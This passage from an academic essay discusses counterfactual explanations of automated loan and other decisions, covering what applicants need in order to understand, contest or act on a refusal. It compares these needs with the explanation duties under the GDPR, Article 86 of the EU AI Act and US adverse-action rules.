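The official interpretation also allows a comparison with all applicants. If their average income is £40,000 and the other averages stay the same, her shortfall on income grows to 0.5 points, and income replaces years in the job as the main reason. So even when understanding comes first, someone still has to choose the comparison group. A published rule helps because the lender makes this choice once for everybody, before it knows whose refusal it will have to explain.

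### What a person needs in order to contest

Huang and Grote think that even an accurate statement of the main reason is not enough for someone who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use the second fact in a challenge because the employer had no right to take race into account. They think this holds whether or not race was the main reason, and whether or not any formula counts a different race as a small change.

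If Huang and Grote are right, a person contesting a decision needs to know whether changing a forbidden feature would have changed the outcome, rather than which counterfactual is closest under anyone's weights. Such a fact about one person doesn't prove discrimination against a whole group, but Huang and Grote don't require that proof. They require information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, even if it may not be enough to overturn the decision.

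They also point out that someone asking for advice accepts the decision and trusts the lender to describe its model honestly, whereas contesting a decision is adversarial, because the person suspects a mistake that the lender may prefer her not to find. They therefore propose letting people choose which changes to test on the model, but limiting the number of tests because unlimited queries could reveal the model or sensitive information.

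This seems to conflict with Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who want to move away from tools that let people explore counterfactuals in real time. But their worry about motivated searching applies much more strongly to the lender than to the applicant, because the lender can hide discrimination by picking one convenient answer out of thousands. An applicant hides nothing if she runs ten queries to look for discrimination and finds that her sex changed the result. A lender could register a standard explanation in advance and still answer her questions.

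The harder problem is that she may not know what to ask. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, the lack of which can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case requires him to avoid too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To see that he has grounds to challenge the prediction, he has to know about the link between diet and iron as well as his own condition. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help people choose their queries and interpret the answers, but accept that this would be expensive.

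Showing people their whole record is an easier way to expose simple mistakes. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for an applicant, her full record will always show the error, but a counterfactual will show it only if it mentions that ratio.

Huang and Grote say that the features useful for contesting a decision tend not to overlap with those useful for acting to change it. This is convincing for discrimination, because people mostly can't change the forbidden features. It is less convincing for other errors, and their own examples involve diet and debt, which people can change. If the invented applicant really owed only £800 on her card, she would see immediately from the advice to get her debt down to £1,000 that the lender's figure was wrong.

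Nothing prevents a lender from serving all three purposes in one letter. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are willing to include advice as long as the company calls it a recommendation and not an explanation. For the invented applicant, the letter could contain the following:

| Purpose | Content |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The lender used her income, savings, card debt and years in the job. Compared with people who just passed, she lost most points on years in the job. |
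| Contesting | With seven years in the job and everything else the same, she would have got the loan. She may ask about a limited number of other changes. |
| Acting | The present model would approve her with a card debt of £1,000 or less, if nothing else changes. |

Her beliefs about what she can change affect only the last row. If the lender keeps those beliefs out of the other two rows, she can rule out changing as many features as she likes without losing information about the refusal.

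### What the law requires

#### The GDPR

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to information about fully automated decisions mainly so that they can express their view and contest the result. The company has to show which data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian court could decide that an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result is clear enough.

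The last point is encouraging for counterfactual explanations in general, but the sentence about card debt would probably not be enough alone. It mentions only one of the four features the lender used, and the applicant couldn't tell from it that the other three mattered. Her weights also had no part in the lender's decision, so they can't help describe the principles it "actually applied". A letter that listed all four features and the change needed in each would be much more likely to be enough.

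Such a letter might reveal the lender's formula, as the earlier calculation showed. The Court ruled that a company can't simply refuse by citing trade secrecy. The company must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

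#### The AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act also applies when a human makes the final decision. The decision must rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade body, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

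It is unclear whether a rejected borrower can rely on this right yet. The EU AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 under its *Article 113*, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Systems that lenders put into service before then may stay outside the Act for longer, because it will cover most of them only if their design changes significantly.

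Once the right applies, the sentence about card debt would be a poor answer to a request under it. That sentence omits the software's role and the applicant's years in the job, which were arguably one of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't require the lender to tell her what would have changed the result, so a counterfactual could accompany the required explanation but not replace it.

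#### US adverse-action notices

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* still describes the duty in these terms in 2026. Under Regulation B, as quoted by Barocas and colleagues in 2019, a lender must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out any principal one. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. In practice, lenders list no more than four reasons.

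These notices list the factors that counted against the applicant, whether or not she can change them, but don't specify how much change would have been enough. Congress wanted the notices to be educational, and the examples in its 1976 records include a short time living in the area and a recent change of job, neither of which an applicant can quickly fix.

A belief-weighted counterfactual would meet the US requirement only if the features it changed happened to include all the principal reasons. The invented applicant's counterfactual does not. Under either comparison that Regulation B's official interpretation suggests, the lender would have to give years in the job and income as reasons, not card debt. The lender could add the advice about card debt to the notice, but could not send it in place of those reasons.
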